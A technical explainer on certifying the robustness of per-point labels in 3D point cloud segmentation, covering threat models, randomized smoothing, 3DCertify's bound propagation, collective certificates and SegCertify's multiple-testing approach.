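# Certified robustness of per-point labels in 3D point cloud segmentation

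## What it means to guarantee many point labels at once

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space. A LiDAR sensor on a car, for example, produces one by sending out pulses of laser light and recording a point wherever a pulse reflects off a surface and returns. Because the set has no order, a neural network that reads it has to give the same answer however the points are listed. PointNet, which many later models build on, does this by computing features for each point separately and then combining them with a function that ignores order, usually the maximum.

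Segmentation assigns a label to every point in a point cloud. In part segmentation, the cloud is a single object and the labels name its parts, such as the wings of an airplane or the legs of a chair. In scene segmentation, the cloud covers a whole scene, such as a street, and the labels are classes such as road or car. A segmentation model is a function f that takes a cloud x of N points and returns N labels, one per point. The label of point n, written fₙ(x), may depend on every point in the cloud.

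Small deliberate changes to a cloud can make such a model mislabel it. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later broke a good number of them. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, cite this pattern as their reason for wanting a proof, which would hold against every attack of a stated kind, including attacks not yet invented. For a model that assigns one label to a whole object, it is fairly obvious what to prove. A segmentation model assigns thousands of labels to one cloud, and altering the cloud puts all of them at risk together, so there are several things one might want to prove.

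### What the attacker may change

Any such proof needs a threat model, the exact set of changes an attacker may make to the input. Usually one number, the budget, limits the total change. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) distinguishes attacks that shift points, attacks that add points and attacks that drop them.

When the attacker only shifts points, each point has a moved counterpart, so we can measure its displacement. The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared displacements over the whole cloud. The l-infinity distance is the largest displacement of any single coordinate, so an l-infinity budget lets every point move anywhere within a box around its original position. The l0 distance counts the points that moved, regardless of how far.

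The choice between l2 and l-infinity matters because neither threat model contains the other, and a proof for one tells us little about the other. For example, in an object of 2,048 points, scaled so that its furthest point is at distance 1 from the centre, an l-infinity budget of 0.01 allows every coordinate of every point to move by 0.01. The l2 size of that change is about 0.78. An l2 budget of 0.17 rules it out but allows an attacker to move a single point by 0.17, which the l-infinity budget forbids.

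Rotating or bending the whole shape also moves points, but it moves them together. Lorenz and colleagues treat rotation, shearing, twisting and tapering as functions of a few parameters. For example, rotation about the vertical axis by an angle θ sends a point (x, y, z) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z). The attacker chooses θ from an interval, and that choice determines the new position of every point. Distance budgets are a poor fit here because a turn of 10 degrees moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by about 0.17. That one point would use up the l2 budget of the last paragraph, and a rotation moves nearly all the points. Rotation therefore gets its own threat model, with the range of angles as the budget.

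Adding or removing points changes the size of the set, so old points can no longer be paired with new ones and, as Naderi and Bajić explain, the l0, l2 and l-infinity distances do not apply. Researchers who study attacks instead use the Hausdorff or Chamfer distance. Both match each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud; Hausdorff takes the largest gap and Chamfer sums the gaps. These distances depend little on how many points change. An attacker could scatter a thousand extra points just above an existing surface and the Hausdorff distance would stay tiny. The number of points added or removed is a more natural budget for a guarantee. Both changes can happen physically in driving, since an object placed at the roadside adds points to a scan and something that blocks the sensor's view removes them.

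### Certificates, and the gap between unchanged and correct

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) defines a certificate as a formal guarantee that the model predicts the same class under any perturbation the threat model permits. The guarantee applies only to the input it was computed for, so a certificate for a point's label in today's scan of a street does not cover tomorrow's scan, which needs its own.

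Most practical certification methods are conservative. They either prove that no permitted change can alter a label or decline to certify it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that such a method may decline even when no harmful change exists. An uncertified label may therefore be safe, but the method has not shown whether it is.

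A certified label can still be wrong. A model that labels every point "road" in every scan never changes its labels, so all of them could be certified for any budget. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), which deals with images, therefore separates stability from accuracy under attack. Stability is the share of labels that stay as they were on the unattacked input, while accuracy under attack is the share that match the true labels. A car could compute stability while driving, because it needs only the model's own output, but accuracy requires human-made reference labels, which in practice are available only for test data. Certified accuracy, the figure that most papers report, is the share of points whose label is both correct and certified. If a model labels 90 percent of points correctly and a method certifies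 80 percent, the certified accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 80 percent, depending on how much the wrong labels overlap with the uncertified ones.

### How noise yields a certificate for one label

One way to certify a label is bound propagation, which tracks the whole range of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer. Another is randomized smoothing, which uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an input x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, and runs the original model, called the base model, on all of them. The smoothed prediction is the label that the base model returns most often.

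Suppose the winning label has probability p under this noise, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed prediction then stays the same for every change to the input whose l2 size is strictly less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and the value grows without limit as p approaches 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674 and R is about 0.169.

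An attacker who shifts the input by δ also shifts the centre of the noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only that the base model returns the winning label on a share p of the copies around x. Among all functions consistent with this, the one that loses the most votes under the shift splits the input space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so the attacker pushes straight towards the losing side. For this function, the vote share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l2 size of the shift. Any base model with the same p keeps at least this share. In the example, a shift of size 0.1 lowers the share from 75 percent to about 61 percent, and a shift of size 0.169 lowers it to 50 percent, at which point the label no longer has a majority. The bound is tight because, for any shift longer than R, the vote would change for some base model with the same p. Certifying a larger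 radius would therefore require knowing more about the model.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on images, but their theorem holds for any base function. The label of one point, fₙ, is a function of the whole cloud, so the theorem applies to each point label separately. R limits the total movement of the entire cloud, measured in the ℓ2 norm. With 2,048 points and R = 0.169, the guarantee covers an attacker who moves one point by almost 0.169 or all of them by about 0.0037 each.

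Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses a lower bound on p in the formula. It guesses the winning label from a small batch of noisy copies, then computes the bound from a larger, separate batch. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains, returning no label. Otherwise the certificate is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α in advance, commonly 0.001. The number of copies limits R. Even if all n copies in the larger batch agree, the bound on p can be no higher than α raised to the power 1/n, which for α = 0.001 and n = 1,000 is about 0.993 and gives a radius of roughly 2.5σ. Reaching 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 copies. Raising σ also increases the radius as long as p does not fall too far, but more noise usually lowers p.

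The risk α applies to each label. These risks add up over thousands of labels, so a segmentation method needs a multiple-testing correction to guarantee all its certificates jointly.

### From one label to many

A guarantee for the whole cloud can take three forms. The strictest is that all N labels hold, but a single point on the seam between two parts can defeat it if the slightest change to the cloud changes that point's label. A weaker guarantee is that every label in a specified set holds. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove guarantees of this form for images and object parts in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. The third form is that at least k of the N labels hold, whatever the attacker does, without specifying which ones.

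Massena and colleagues separate two questions that a guarantee about k can answer. The first is how bad the result can get for a given attack budget, which means fixing the budget and finding k. The second is how large a budget the attacker needs to make the result that bad, which means fixing k and finding the budget.

If labels are certified one at a time against the same threat model, they also hold together. Each certificate guarantees that fₙ(x′) = fₙ(x) for its point n and every permitted input x′, so no permitted input can change any certified label. The number of labels certified this way, called the naive count, is therefore always a valid value of k.

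The naive count of individually certified labels may be much too low. Consider a scan with three parked cars, far apart, each covered by 100 points. The attacker can move 20 points anywhere in the scan. Suppose that moving 20 points close to a car is enough to flip all 100 of its labels, that 19 are too few to flip any, and that points near one car don't affect the labels of another. Then no label has a certificate, because some attack can flip each one, and the naive count is 0. But the attacker has to choose a single altered scan, so the 20 points can flip only one car's labels, and the 200 labels on the other two cars hold. With 40 points, the attacker could flip two cars and leave only 100 labels unchanged. At least 200 labels are therefore guaranteed to hold for any budget up to 39 moved points.

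The reason is the order in which one takes the minimum and the sum. Write 1[·] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

min over x′ of Σₙ 1[fₙ(x′) = fₙ(x)]  ≥  Σₙ min over x′ of 1[fₙ(x′) = fₙ(x)].

On the left, the attacker picks one input x′ and we count the surviving labels. On the right, the attacker may pick a different x′ for each label. The inequality holds because, for any fixed x′, each term on the left is at least as large as its own minimum. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), who label nodes in graphs in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, identify the use of the right-hand side as the flaw in earlier practice, because all the predictions share one input. A collective certificate is a proven lower bound on the left-hand side.

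Computing the left-hand side exactly is usually out of reach, so one works with base certificates, the per-label proofs that serve as ingredients. For any one altered input, one counts the labels whose base certificates cover that input, and then searches for the altered input that makes this count smallest. The result lies between the true number of survivors and the naive count. (The search itself is an optimization problem, and its size is a practical concern.)

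*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) explains that the search gains nothing if each base certificate is only a radius around the whole input. Any altered input at the full distance allowed by the budget falls outside every certificate with a smaller radius at once, so the number of labels still guaranteed equals the naive count. In the example of the parked cars, if each base certificate holds only when at most 19 points of the scan move, all 300 fail as soon as 20 points move anywhere. The 200 labels could still be guaranteed in that example because points near one car do not affect the labels of another.

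### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a point's label is the part of the input that can affect that label when the input stays within the permitted set. If two labels have receptive fields that don't overlap, an attacker must divide the budget between them to change both.

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and their co-authors define a label's receptive field as everything that could influence the label under any permitted input, because an attack can enlarge the field. Their example is a two-layer graph network, in which each node's label depends on nodes up to two links away. An attacker who may add links can bring any node into that neighbourhood, so the receptive field has to include every node. A similar problem arises with point clouds, because many networks gather information from nearby points, and an attacker can move or add a point so that it becomes nearby. Where a network does limit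 its reach, the receptive-field radius is the distance beyond which a changed point cannot affect a label. A moved point can affect the label if either its old or its new position is within that radius.

Some networks have no such limit. PointNet takes a maximum over all points and uses the result to compute every label, so the receptive field of each label is the entire cloud. Without some form of locality, a collective certificate built from base certificates gives only the naive count.

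## Part labels under rotation: 3DCertify and DeepPoly

Every PointNet label depends on the whole cloud, so an attacker who can move points freely can affect any label. Certification is easier when the attacker can only rotate the object about its vertical axis, because the attacker then controls only the angle. Lorenz and colleagues built 3DCertify for threat models of this kind and present it as the first verifier for point cloud models. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change allowed by the threat model alters a network's output on a given input. Lorenz and colleagues tested 3DCertify on object classification, where the network gives one label to the whole cloud, and on part segmentation.

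3DCertify uses bound propagation. It first bounds each coordinate of each rotated point above and below by linear functions of the angle, then carries linear bounds through the network, layer by layer, to the scores that determine the label. The resulting certificate covers the network itself, not a smoothed version, and holds with certainty rather than with high probability.

### Straight lines around a rotating point

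Rotation by θ moves the x coordinate of a point to x cos θ − y sin θ. That is a curve in θ, and the network verifiers on which 3DCertify builds need straight lines. Lorenz and colleagues therefore use a first-order Taylor expansion. For an angle range with midpoint t, they take the tangent to the curve at t and add the error term

R = ½ (θ − t)² f″(ξ),

where f″ is the second derivative of the coordinate with respect to the angle and ξ is an unknown angle between t and θ. They bound R with interval arithmetic, which replaces every quantity in a formula by the whole range of values it can take and computes the range of the result. The tangent plus the largest possible R gives the upper line, and the tangent plus the smallest possible R gives the lower one.

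Their worked example is the point (1, 1, 1) under any rotation of up to 90 degrees either way, which is π/2 or about 1.571 radians. The midpoint is 0, and the tangent for the x coordinate is 1 − θ. The second derivative is −cos ξ + sin ξ. Over this range cos ξ lies between 0 and 1 and sin ξ between −1 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the second derivative between −2 and 1. Multiplying by θ²/2, which lies between 0 and π²/8, gives

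−π²/4 ≤ R ≤ π²/8,

or roughly −2.47 to 1.23. The y coordinate has the same error range.

These bounds are valid but very loose. The exact error, cos θ − sin θ − 1 + θ, stays between −1.57 and 0. Interval arithmetic overestimates this range because it bounds cos ξ and sin ξ separately, which allows cos ξ = 1 and sin ξ = −1 at the same time. At −90 degrees the upper line allows an x coordinate as large as 3.80, although the point is always 1.41 from the axis.

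For the same point and a range of 2.5 degrees (0.0436 radians) either way, θ²/2 is at most 0.00095 and the second derivative lies between −1.04 and −0.96, so R lies between about −0.001 and 0. The range of angles is 36 times narrower, and the error bound is about 2,500 times smaller. Most of the reduction comes from the square in the formula, since 36² is 1,296, and the rest from the tighter ranges for sine and cosine.

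This is why Lorenz and colleagues split the angle range. To certify a label for ±5 degrees, they run the verifier once on the angles from −5 to 0 and once on those from 0 to 5, so each piece has a half-width of 2.5 degrees. If the label holds on both pieces, it holds on the whole range. The number of pieces grows quickly when several angles vary. With 5-degree pieces, a range of ±10 degrees needs 4 pieces for rotation about one axis but 4³ = 64 for rotation about all three, and more parameters multiply the number again.

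The Taylor method works for any transformation with continuous second derivatives, including twisting and tapering. Lorenz and colleagues compared it with a 3D adaptation of DeepG, an older method for images that finds nearly optimal linear bounds by sampling and optimization. The two methods certify almost the same number of objects, but computing the bounds for a rotation of a 300,000-point cloud takes about 0.1 seconds with the Taylor method and about 25 minutes with DeepG.

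### One upper and one lower bound per neuron

For the network itself, 3DCertify relies mainly on DeepPoly, a verifier that Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019. For every neuron, DeepPoly stores a smallest and a largest possible value, along with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. A linear layer needs no approximation, because its output is already a weighted sum of its inputs. Nonlinear steps do, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If the input x of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between the lines 0 and (x + 1)/2, and the verifier loses precision because of the gap between them.

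To certify a label, DeepPoly computes a lower bound on that label's score minus each rival's score. It replaces each neuron in this difference with its linear bound in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this layer by layer until only the input remains. In 3DCertify the input is the rotation angle θ, so the result is a linear function of one variable, and its minimum lies at one end of the range of angles. If this minimum is positive for every rival, no angle in the range can change the label.

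Keeping θ in the formulas lets the verifier account for all the points turning together. Over ±2.5 degrees, the x coordinate of (1, 1, 1) moves by about 0.044 either way. A verifier that stores only this interval must prove that the label stays the same even if every point moves independently within its own small box. The linear bounds place the coordinate at 1 − θ to within 0.001, with the same θ for every point. If turning the object raises one feature and lowers another so that the effects cancel in the score, they largely cancel in the bound too.

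### The maximum over all points

PointNet takes the maximum of each feature over all points, so with 1,024 points each maximum has 1,024 inputs. Verifiers for image networks were built for pooling over a few values, and Lorenz and colleagues show that DeepPoly's bounds become much looser just after PointNet's max-pooling layer.

For the maximum y of several inputs x₁, x₂, and so on, DeepPoly uses the lower bound y ≥ xⱼ, where xⱼ is the input with the highest guaranteed minimum. This bound varies with the rotation angle because xⱼ does. The upper bound is a constant, the largest value that any input can reach, so it does not change with the angle.

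3DCertify first checks whether one input always exceeds the others. If so, the maximum equals that input and there is nothing to approximate. Otherwise it considers every case (x₁ is largest, x₂ is largest, and so on) and computes the convex hull of all of them together, the smallest shape without dents that contains every case. Lorenz and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Either could be the larger. The convex hull has two upper faces:

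y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂  and  y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

DeepPoly allows only one upper bound, so 3DCertify keeps the face whose right-hand side has the smaller maximum. These maxima are 1.25 and 1, so it keeps y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂, whereas DeepPoly would use y ≤ 1. Both methods use y ≥ x₂ as the lower bound. When x₂ is 0, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is 0.25 for 3DCertify and 1 for DeepPoly. Averaged over all values of x₂, 3DCertify's gap is also a quarter of DeepPoly's. Lorenz and colleagues cannot prove that their choice is always tighter than DeepPoly's, but it was at least as good at every cloud size they tried.

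The time needed to compute a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so computing one for 1,024 points at once is infeasible. 3DCertify instead takes maxima over small groups, then maxima of those maxima, until one value is left. In a test with 64 points, group sizes of 4, 8 and 12 all certified 93.5 percent of objects, but the average time per object rose with group size from 56 to 119 seconds, so larger groups appear to have no benefit.

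### From one label per object to one label per point

The pooled features describe the whole object and are the same for every point, so a segmentation network has to combine them with features specific to each point. In the PointNet version that Lorenz and colleagues certify, four linear layers process each point separately and produce 64, 128, 256 and 128 features, respectively. The network takes the maximum of each of the last 128 features across all points. A repeat layer copies these 128 maxima to every point, and a concatenate layer joins them to that point's features from the first three layers. Three more layers turn the resulting 576 numbers for each point into a score for each part.

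DeepPoly could not handle this design because existing verifiers were built for networks in which every layer has a single predecessor, and the concatenate layer has several. When DeepPoly works backwards from a score and reaches that layer, some terms belong to the maximum and others to each of the first three layers, and all of them have to be combined again further back. Lorenz and colleagues wrote code that follows several branches, along with new bounds for the repeat and concatenate layers. These bounds are exact because both layers only copy numbers, so each output can be set equal to the neuron it copies.

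3DCertify tested its method on ShapeNet-Part, a collection of 3D objects with a part label for every point, using 64 points per object. The network reached an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.82. IoU is the number of points in both the predicted and the true part divided by the number in either, so a perfect score is 1. Among the points that the network labelled correctly, 3DCertify certified 96.5 percent for all rotations of up to 5 degrees either way about the vertical axis, and 95.6 percent for up to 10 degrees. Plain interval bounds certified 44.1 and 32.2 percent for the same two ranges. A stronger baseline, which refines intervals by splitting them many times, certified 50.5 and 46.5 percent. With 1,024 points per object, 3DCertify still certified 95.5 percent for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

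These shares leave out the points that the network mislabeled. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) converts the figures for the DeepG variant into certified accuracy, which is 85.7 percent at 5 degrees and 84.8 percent at 10. The conversion implies that the network labels about 89 percent of points correctly. At 5 degrees, it therefore mislabels more than three times as many points as it labels correctly without certification.

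The number of certified labels is a naive collective certificate for the object, since it counts only the labels that hold on every piece of the angle range. We could get a slightly better one by counting the labels that hold on each piece and taking the smallest count. This count is a valid certificate because any angle the attacker picks lies in some piece, and it is never lower than the naive count. Lorenz and colleagues do not report it, but it would add little, since about 96 percent of correct labels are already certified.

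### What a rotation certificate leaves open

A cloud of 64 points has 192 coordinates. Rotations of up to 5 degrees trace a short curve through this 192-dimensional space, and the certificates cover only the clouds on that curve. If someone moves only one point on a chair leg, the resulting cloud lies off the curve, so the certificates don't cover it, even if the change is much smaller than the movement a 5-degree rotation causes.

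Such a nudge could be serious because of how the network is built. Each of the 128 pooled features takes its value from the point where that feature is largest. An attacker who moves one point to a place where its features are unusually large can change many of the pooled features, and the repeat layer passes the new values to every point in the object. The PointNet paper reports that many points can move without changing the pooled features, as long as they stay within a certain shape around the object, but an attacker can place a point outside that shape.

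Lorenz and colleagues also tested 3DCertify against points that move independently, though only for classification. They scaled each object to fit in a sphere of radius 1 and allowed each coordinate to change by up to 0.01. 3DCertify certified no objects for a network with ordinary training. After training that penalizes loose interval bounds, it certified 91.4 percent of objects with 64 points, while the network's accuracy fell from 85.7 to 77.6 percent. For a similarly trained network with 2,048 points, it certified 94.9 percent. This threat model is much more demanding than rotation, but it excludes an attacker who moves one point a long way.

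Another limit is that 3DCertify leaves T-Nets out of its models. These small subnetworks of the standard PointNet improve accuracy by predicting a matrix and multiplying the points or their features by it. 3DCertify omits them because the product of two quantities that both depend on the input is hard to enclose between lines. *3DVerifier* (Mu and Ruan, 2022) later proposed linear bounds for these multiplications and reports faster and tighter results than earlier verifiers.

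### Precision and the number of points

Lorenz and colleagues measured how their certificates depend on cloud size for classification on ModelNet40, a set of objects in 40 categories. They used rotations of up to 3 degrees about the vertical axis, without splitting the range. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified objects that each method certifies. The last column is from *3DeformRS* by Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022), who ran a smoothing method on the same network weights.

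| Points per object | DeepPoly's max-pool bound | 3DCertify | 3DeformRS (smoothed model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| 64 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 97.8 |
| 256 | 51.1 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 28.1 | 37.1 | 100 |

With more points, more of them could have the largest value for any given feature, and the bound on the maximum has to allow for all of them. The convex hulls reduce the decline but do not eliminate it. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) tightens the max-pool bound further and tests it on PointNet classifiers of several sizes. The last column suggests that the networks remain stable under small rotations as clouds grow, so the decline in the middle columns probably comes from the bounds.

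The 95.5 percent for part segmentation with 1,024 points looks inconsistent with the 37.1 percent here. The angle ranges barely explain the gap, since the half-width is 3 degrees in the table and would be 2.5 in the segmentation test if that test used the same 5-degree pieces as the smaller one. The network designs are a likelier reason. The classifier decides from 1,024 pooled features alone, so every loose bound on a maximum affects its result. In the segmentation network, 448 of the 576 numbers used to predict each label never pass through the maximum. Lorenz and colleagues do not discuss the difference, and a segmentation network that relied more on its global features might well be harder to certify.

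Smoothing methods avoid the max-pool problem because they only count votes. 3DeformRS and TPC both rotate the object by many random angles and take the most common prediction. Rotating by α and then by β about a fixed axis is the same as rotating by α + β, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies directly to the angle, and the certified radius is in degrees. The certificates are probabilistic and hold for the smoothed model.

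Pérez and colleagues tested four architectures, but only on classifying whole objects. Chu and colleagues also tested segmentation, using a 64-point PointNet on ShapeNet. They report certified accuracies of 87.8 percent for rotations of up to 5 degrees, 86.1 percent for up to 10 degrees, and 70.8 percent for all rotations about the vertical axis. The improvement over 3DCertify at small angles is modest, about 2 percentage points at 5 degrees, and some of it could come from differences in training. 3DCertify reports no segmentation result for all rotations. Chu and colleagues use a confidence level of 99.9 percent. If that applies to each label separately, the chance of at least one false certificate among 64 points could be as high as 6.4 percent.

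Smoothing is also faster. Pérez and colleagues report that on a CPU 3DCertify needed about 13,000 seconds to certify a 64-point PointNet for rotations of 1 degree and up to 89,000 seconds for 10 degrees, while their own method needed about 40 seconds per noise level. They tried up to 18 noise levels and kept the best one for each object, which favours their method a little because each noise level defines a different smoothed model.

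### Sampling the outputs of a large network

Neither 3DCertify nor the two smoothing papers tested segmentation on point clouds close to the size of a LiDAR scan, which has roughly 100,000 points. The fast Taylor bounds for 300,000 points cover only the input stage, and the network still has to be verified. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, certify much larger segmentation networks, but only for images. They ran two leading deterministic verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NNV, on three of these networks, and both ran out of memory.

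Their method samples the network's outputs instead of bounding each layer. They choose a set of permitted inputs and a probability distribution over it, then run the network on random draws from that distribution. They build a convex hull of the output scores from 4,000 draws. This hull will miss some outputs, so they take 8,000 fresh draws and measure how far each output lies from its nearest point in the hull, using what they call a clipping block. The reachable set is the hull widened by the second-largest of these distances (after some rescaling). A pixel counts as robust if its original label scores above all others everywhere in this set.

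Exactly one of the 8,000 distances exceeds the cut-off. If the widened set missed more than one draw in 1,000, we would expect at least eight misses among 8,000 draws, and the chance of seeing at most one would be about 0.3 percent. So with confidence 0.997, a new random draw lands inside the set with probability at least 0.999. The set covers all the scores together, so this guarantee applies to every robust pixel at once, with no correction for the number of pixels. This kind of argument is called conformal inference.

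The networks have between 5.5 and 66 million parameters. For BiSeNet, a network with 12.5 million parameters that labels street images of 720 by 960 pixels, a run averaged 18.3 minutes. The largest network, HRNetV2, took 3.5 minutes with a simpler version of the method that uses boxes instead of a hull and a lower probability of 0.99. On Cityscapes street images, that simpler version left 0.06 percent of pixels undecided for changes of l2 size up to 0.17, compared with 7 percent for the smoothing method of Fischer and colleagues. A LiDAR scan with 100,000 points and 19 classes would produce 1.9 million scores, fewer than HRNetV2's 2.5 million, so output size would not prevent trying the method on point clouds.

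The guarantee concerns random inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. It can hold even when there are harmful inputs, as long as they make up less than a thousandth of the distribution. The difference between random and chosen inputs is very large in high dimensions. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million numbers, so a uniformly random change of l2 size 0.17 has a component of only about 0.00007 in any particular direction, while an attacker would put the whole 0.17 into the most damaging direction. The 0.06 percent is therefore closer to a result about harmless noise than to one about attacks, and comparing it with the smoothing figure, which covers the worst case, is misleading. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees differ and leave an extension to worst-case distributions for future work.

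The objection is much weaker when the attacker controls only one angle. If the angle is drawn uniformly from ±5 degrees, the uncovered thousandth amounts to 0.01 degrees in total, and it would be unusual for a label to flip only within such small intervals. For rotations, sampling could therefore plausibly extend results like 3DCertify's to networks and scans that bound propagation cannot handle, with a small and explicit risk. When an attacker moves individual points, each additional point adds three dimensions, and random sampling soon stops being informative.

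## Part labels under random noise: SegCertify and abstention

3DCertify certifies part labels when the whole object rotates. Attacks that move points separately need a different proof, and Fischer and colleagues give one based on randomized smoothing. Their procedure, SegCertify, certifies a point's label if most noisy copies of the input agree on it, and abstains otherwise. They tested it on street images, everyday photographs and ShapeNet objects.

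### Why direct smoothing fails

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to a function that returns one label. Segmentation would fit if we treated the complete list of N labels as one class, but then two noisy copies would count as votes for the same class only if they agreed on every point. Fischer and colleagues point out that a single unstable point defeats this approach, because if noise flips one label in half the copies, no complete list can get more than half the votes. Many slightly unstable points have the same effect. If each of 2,048 labels held in 99.9 percent of copies, and the labels flipped independently, only about 13 percent of copies would agree on the whole list.

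The other direct approach is to certify each label separately, using the same noisy copies for all of them. A single radius for the whole cloud is then the smallest of the N radii, and if any point abstains, the cloud has no radius. The risk α of a false certificate also adds up over the labels. For 2,048 points and α = 0.001, the total is above 1, so there is no joint guarantee. In a scan of 120,000 points, there could be 120 false certificates on average. Running each test at α/N restores the joint guarantee, but each label then needs stronger evidence, which requires more noisy copies or leads to more abstentions.

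### A threshold for the vote

SegCertify gives up on certifying every point. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least 0.5 and below 1. For each point, the smoothed model returns the most frequent label only if that label's probability under the noise exceeds τ, and otherwise it abstains on that point. Every label it does return has a vote share above τ, so the single-label theorem gives all of them the same radius,

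R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is again about 0.169. Only the unstable points now lose their labels. A higher τ gives a larger radius but fewer labels. Because all points share a single radius, a label with 99.9 percent of the votes gets no more protection than one with 76 percent.

Fischer and colleagues state that if the smoothed model returns a label for a point, it returns the same label after any shift of l2 size up to R. Their proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that the label keeps a majority of the votes around the attacked cloud. If that majority is smaller than τ, the model abstains. For example, with σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, a shift of size 0.1 can lower a label's share of the votes from 80 percent to about 67 percent, so a rerun on the attacked cloud may return no label for that point. It cannot return a different label, except through a sampling error, because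 no other label can hold more than half the votes.

An attacker within the budget can therefore erase certified labels but not replace them. Whether that matters depends on how the system handles unlabelled points. To prevent erasure too, a user could require a higher vote share on the original cloud. At τ = 0.75, a label with more than 91.1 percent of the votes there stays above 75 percent everywhere within the radius.

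### Testing thousands of labels together

Like the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, SegCertify guesses each point's label from a first batch of noisy copies, then counts how often that guess comes up in a second batch of n copies. The second batch must be separate because, if the same copies were used for both steps, a label that won by luck would seem more likely under noise than it is.

For each point, SegCertify runs a one-sided binomial test. The p-value is the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if the true share were only τ, and SegCertify returns the label if the p-value is small enough. With 1,000 copies and τ = 0.75, a count of 800 has a p-value of about 0.0001. That would pass a single test at α = 0.001, but with 2,048 points the threshold has to be stricter.

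The simplest correction, Bonferroni, accepts only p-values of at most α/N, which is about 0.0000005 for 2,048 points. The count must then reach about 816 out of 1,000. Points whose true share lies between 75 percent and roughly 82 percent will mostly get no label, although the smoothed model in the theorem would label them.

Holm's correction is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N−1), and so on up to α, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. The chance of any false certificate is still at most α. Suppose that m of the N guesses truly have a share of τ or less. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has accepted at most N−m others, so the limit at that step is at most α/m. A false certificate therefore requires at least one of these m p-values to be at most α/m, which has probability at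 most m · α/m = α. Neither correction assumes that the tests are independent, which is essential here because all points share the same noisy copies and neighbouring labels tend to flip together.

With probability at least 1−α, all the labels that SegCertify returns simultaneously remain the majority labels under random noise for every attack of l2 size up to R. Counting the returned labels therefore gives the number of certified points in the whole cloud, with no further correction for multiple testing.

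Holm's advantage was small in practice. Compared with Holm's correction, Bonferroni's lowered certified accuracy by less than half a percentage point in every ShapeNet setting that Fischer and colleagues tried, and by at most 1.25 points on street images. Since the Holm step takes about 0.1 seconds per image, there is little reason not to use it.

They also simulated 100 labels, of which 99 had an error rate of γ under noise and one had an error rate of 5γ. Certifying the whole list of labels as one class failed almost as soon as γ rose above zero. Certifying labels separately, with one radius for all, worked until the noisier label no longer had a clear majority, then failed completely. SegCertify certified gradually fewer labels as γ rose. Fischer and colleagues attribute this mainly to wrong guesses in the first batch of 100 copies, but that explanation is hard to accept for the 99 ordinary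 labels. Even at γ = 0.1, the largest value they tried, a label that is right in 90 percent of copies will practically always win a vote among 100. The second batch is the likelier cause. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a label needs about 93 agreeing votes to pass the test at the Bonferroni-corrected level, and one with a 90 percent share usually falls short. With 1,000 copies in each batch, SegCertify certified nearly everything.

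### How many noisy copies it takes

The cheapest possible case is a unanimous vote. If all n copies agree, the p-value is τ multiplied by itself n times, so Bonferroni's test passes when

τⁿ ≤ α/N, that is, when n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

Holm's correction needs the same n, because its first comparison also uses α/N and a failure there ends the procedure. At α = 0.001 the numbers are:

| Threshold τ | Copies for 2,048 points | Copies for 120,000 points |
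|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 51 | 65 |
| 0.99 | 1,446 | 1,851 |

The number of copies needed, n, grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. A LiDAR scan with 59 times as many points as a ShapeNet object needs only 14 more copies at τ = 0.75. The threshold τ matters much more, because each agreeing vote is weaker evidence for a share above 99 percent than for one above 75 percent. These counts are minimums that assume every copy agrees. If only 90 percent agree, passing at τ = 0.75 takes about 175 copies for 2,048 points and about 230 for 120,000.

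The formula also explains a sharp drop in certified accuracy that Fischer and colleagues found on Cityscapes street images. With 300 copies, accuracy declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, and solving the inequality for τ with n = 300 gives 0.931. Above that value SegCertify cannot certify any pixel, even one on which all 300 copies agree. Fischer and colleagues also attribute the collapse to the number of copies, and with more copies it would occur at a higher τ. For 2,048 points and 1,000 copies the limit is about 0.985, so a test at τ = 0.99 needs more copies, and they used 10,000.

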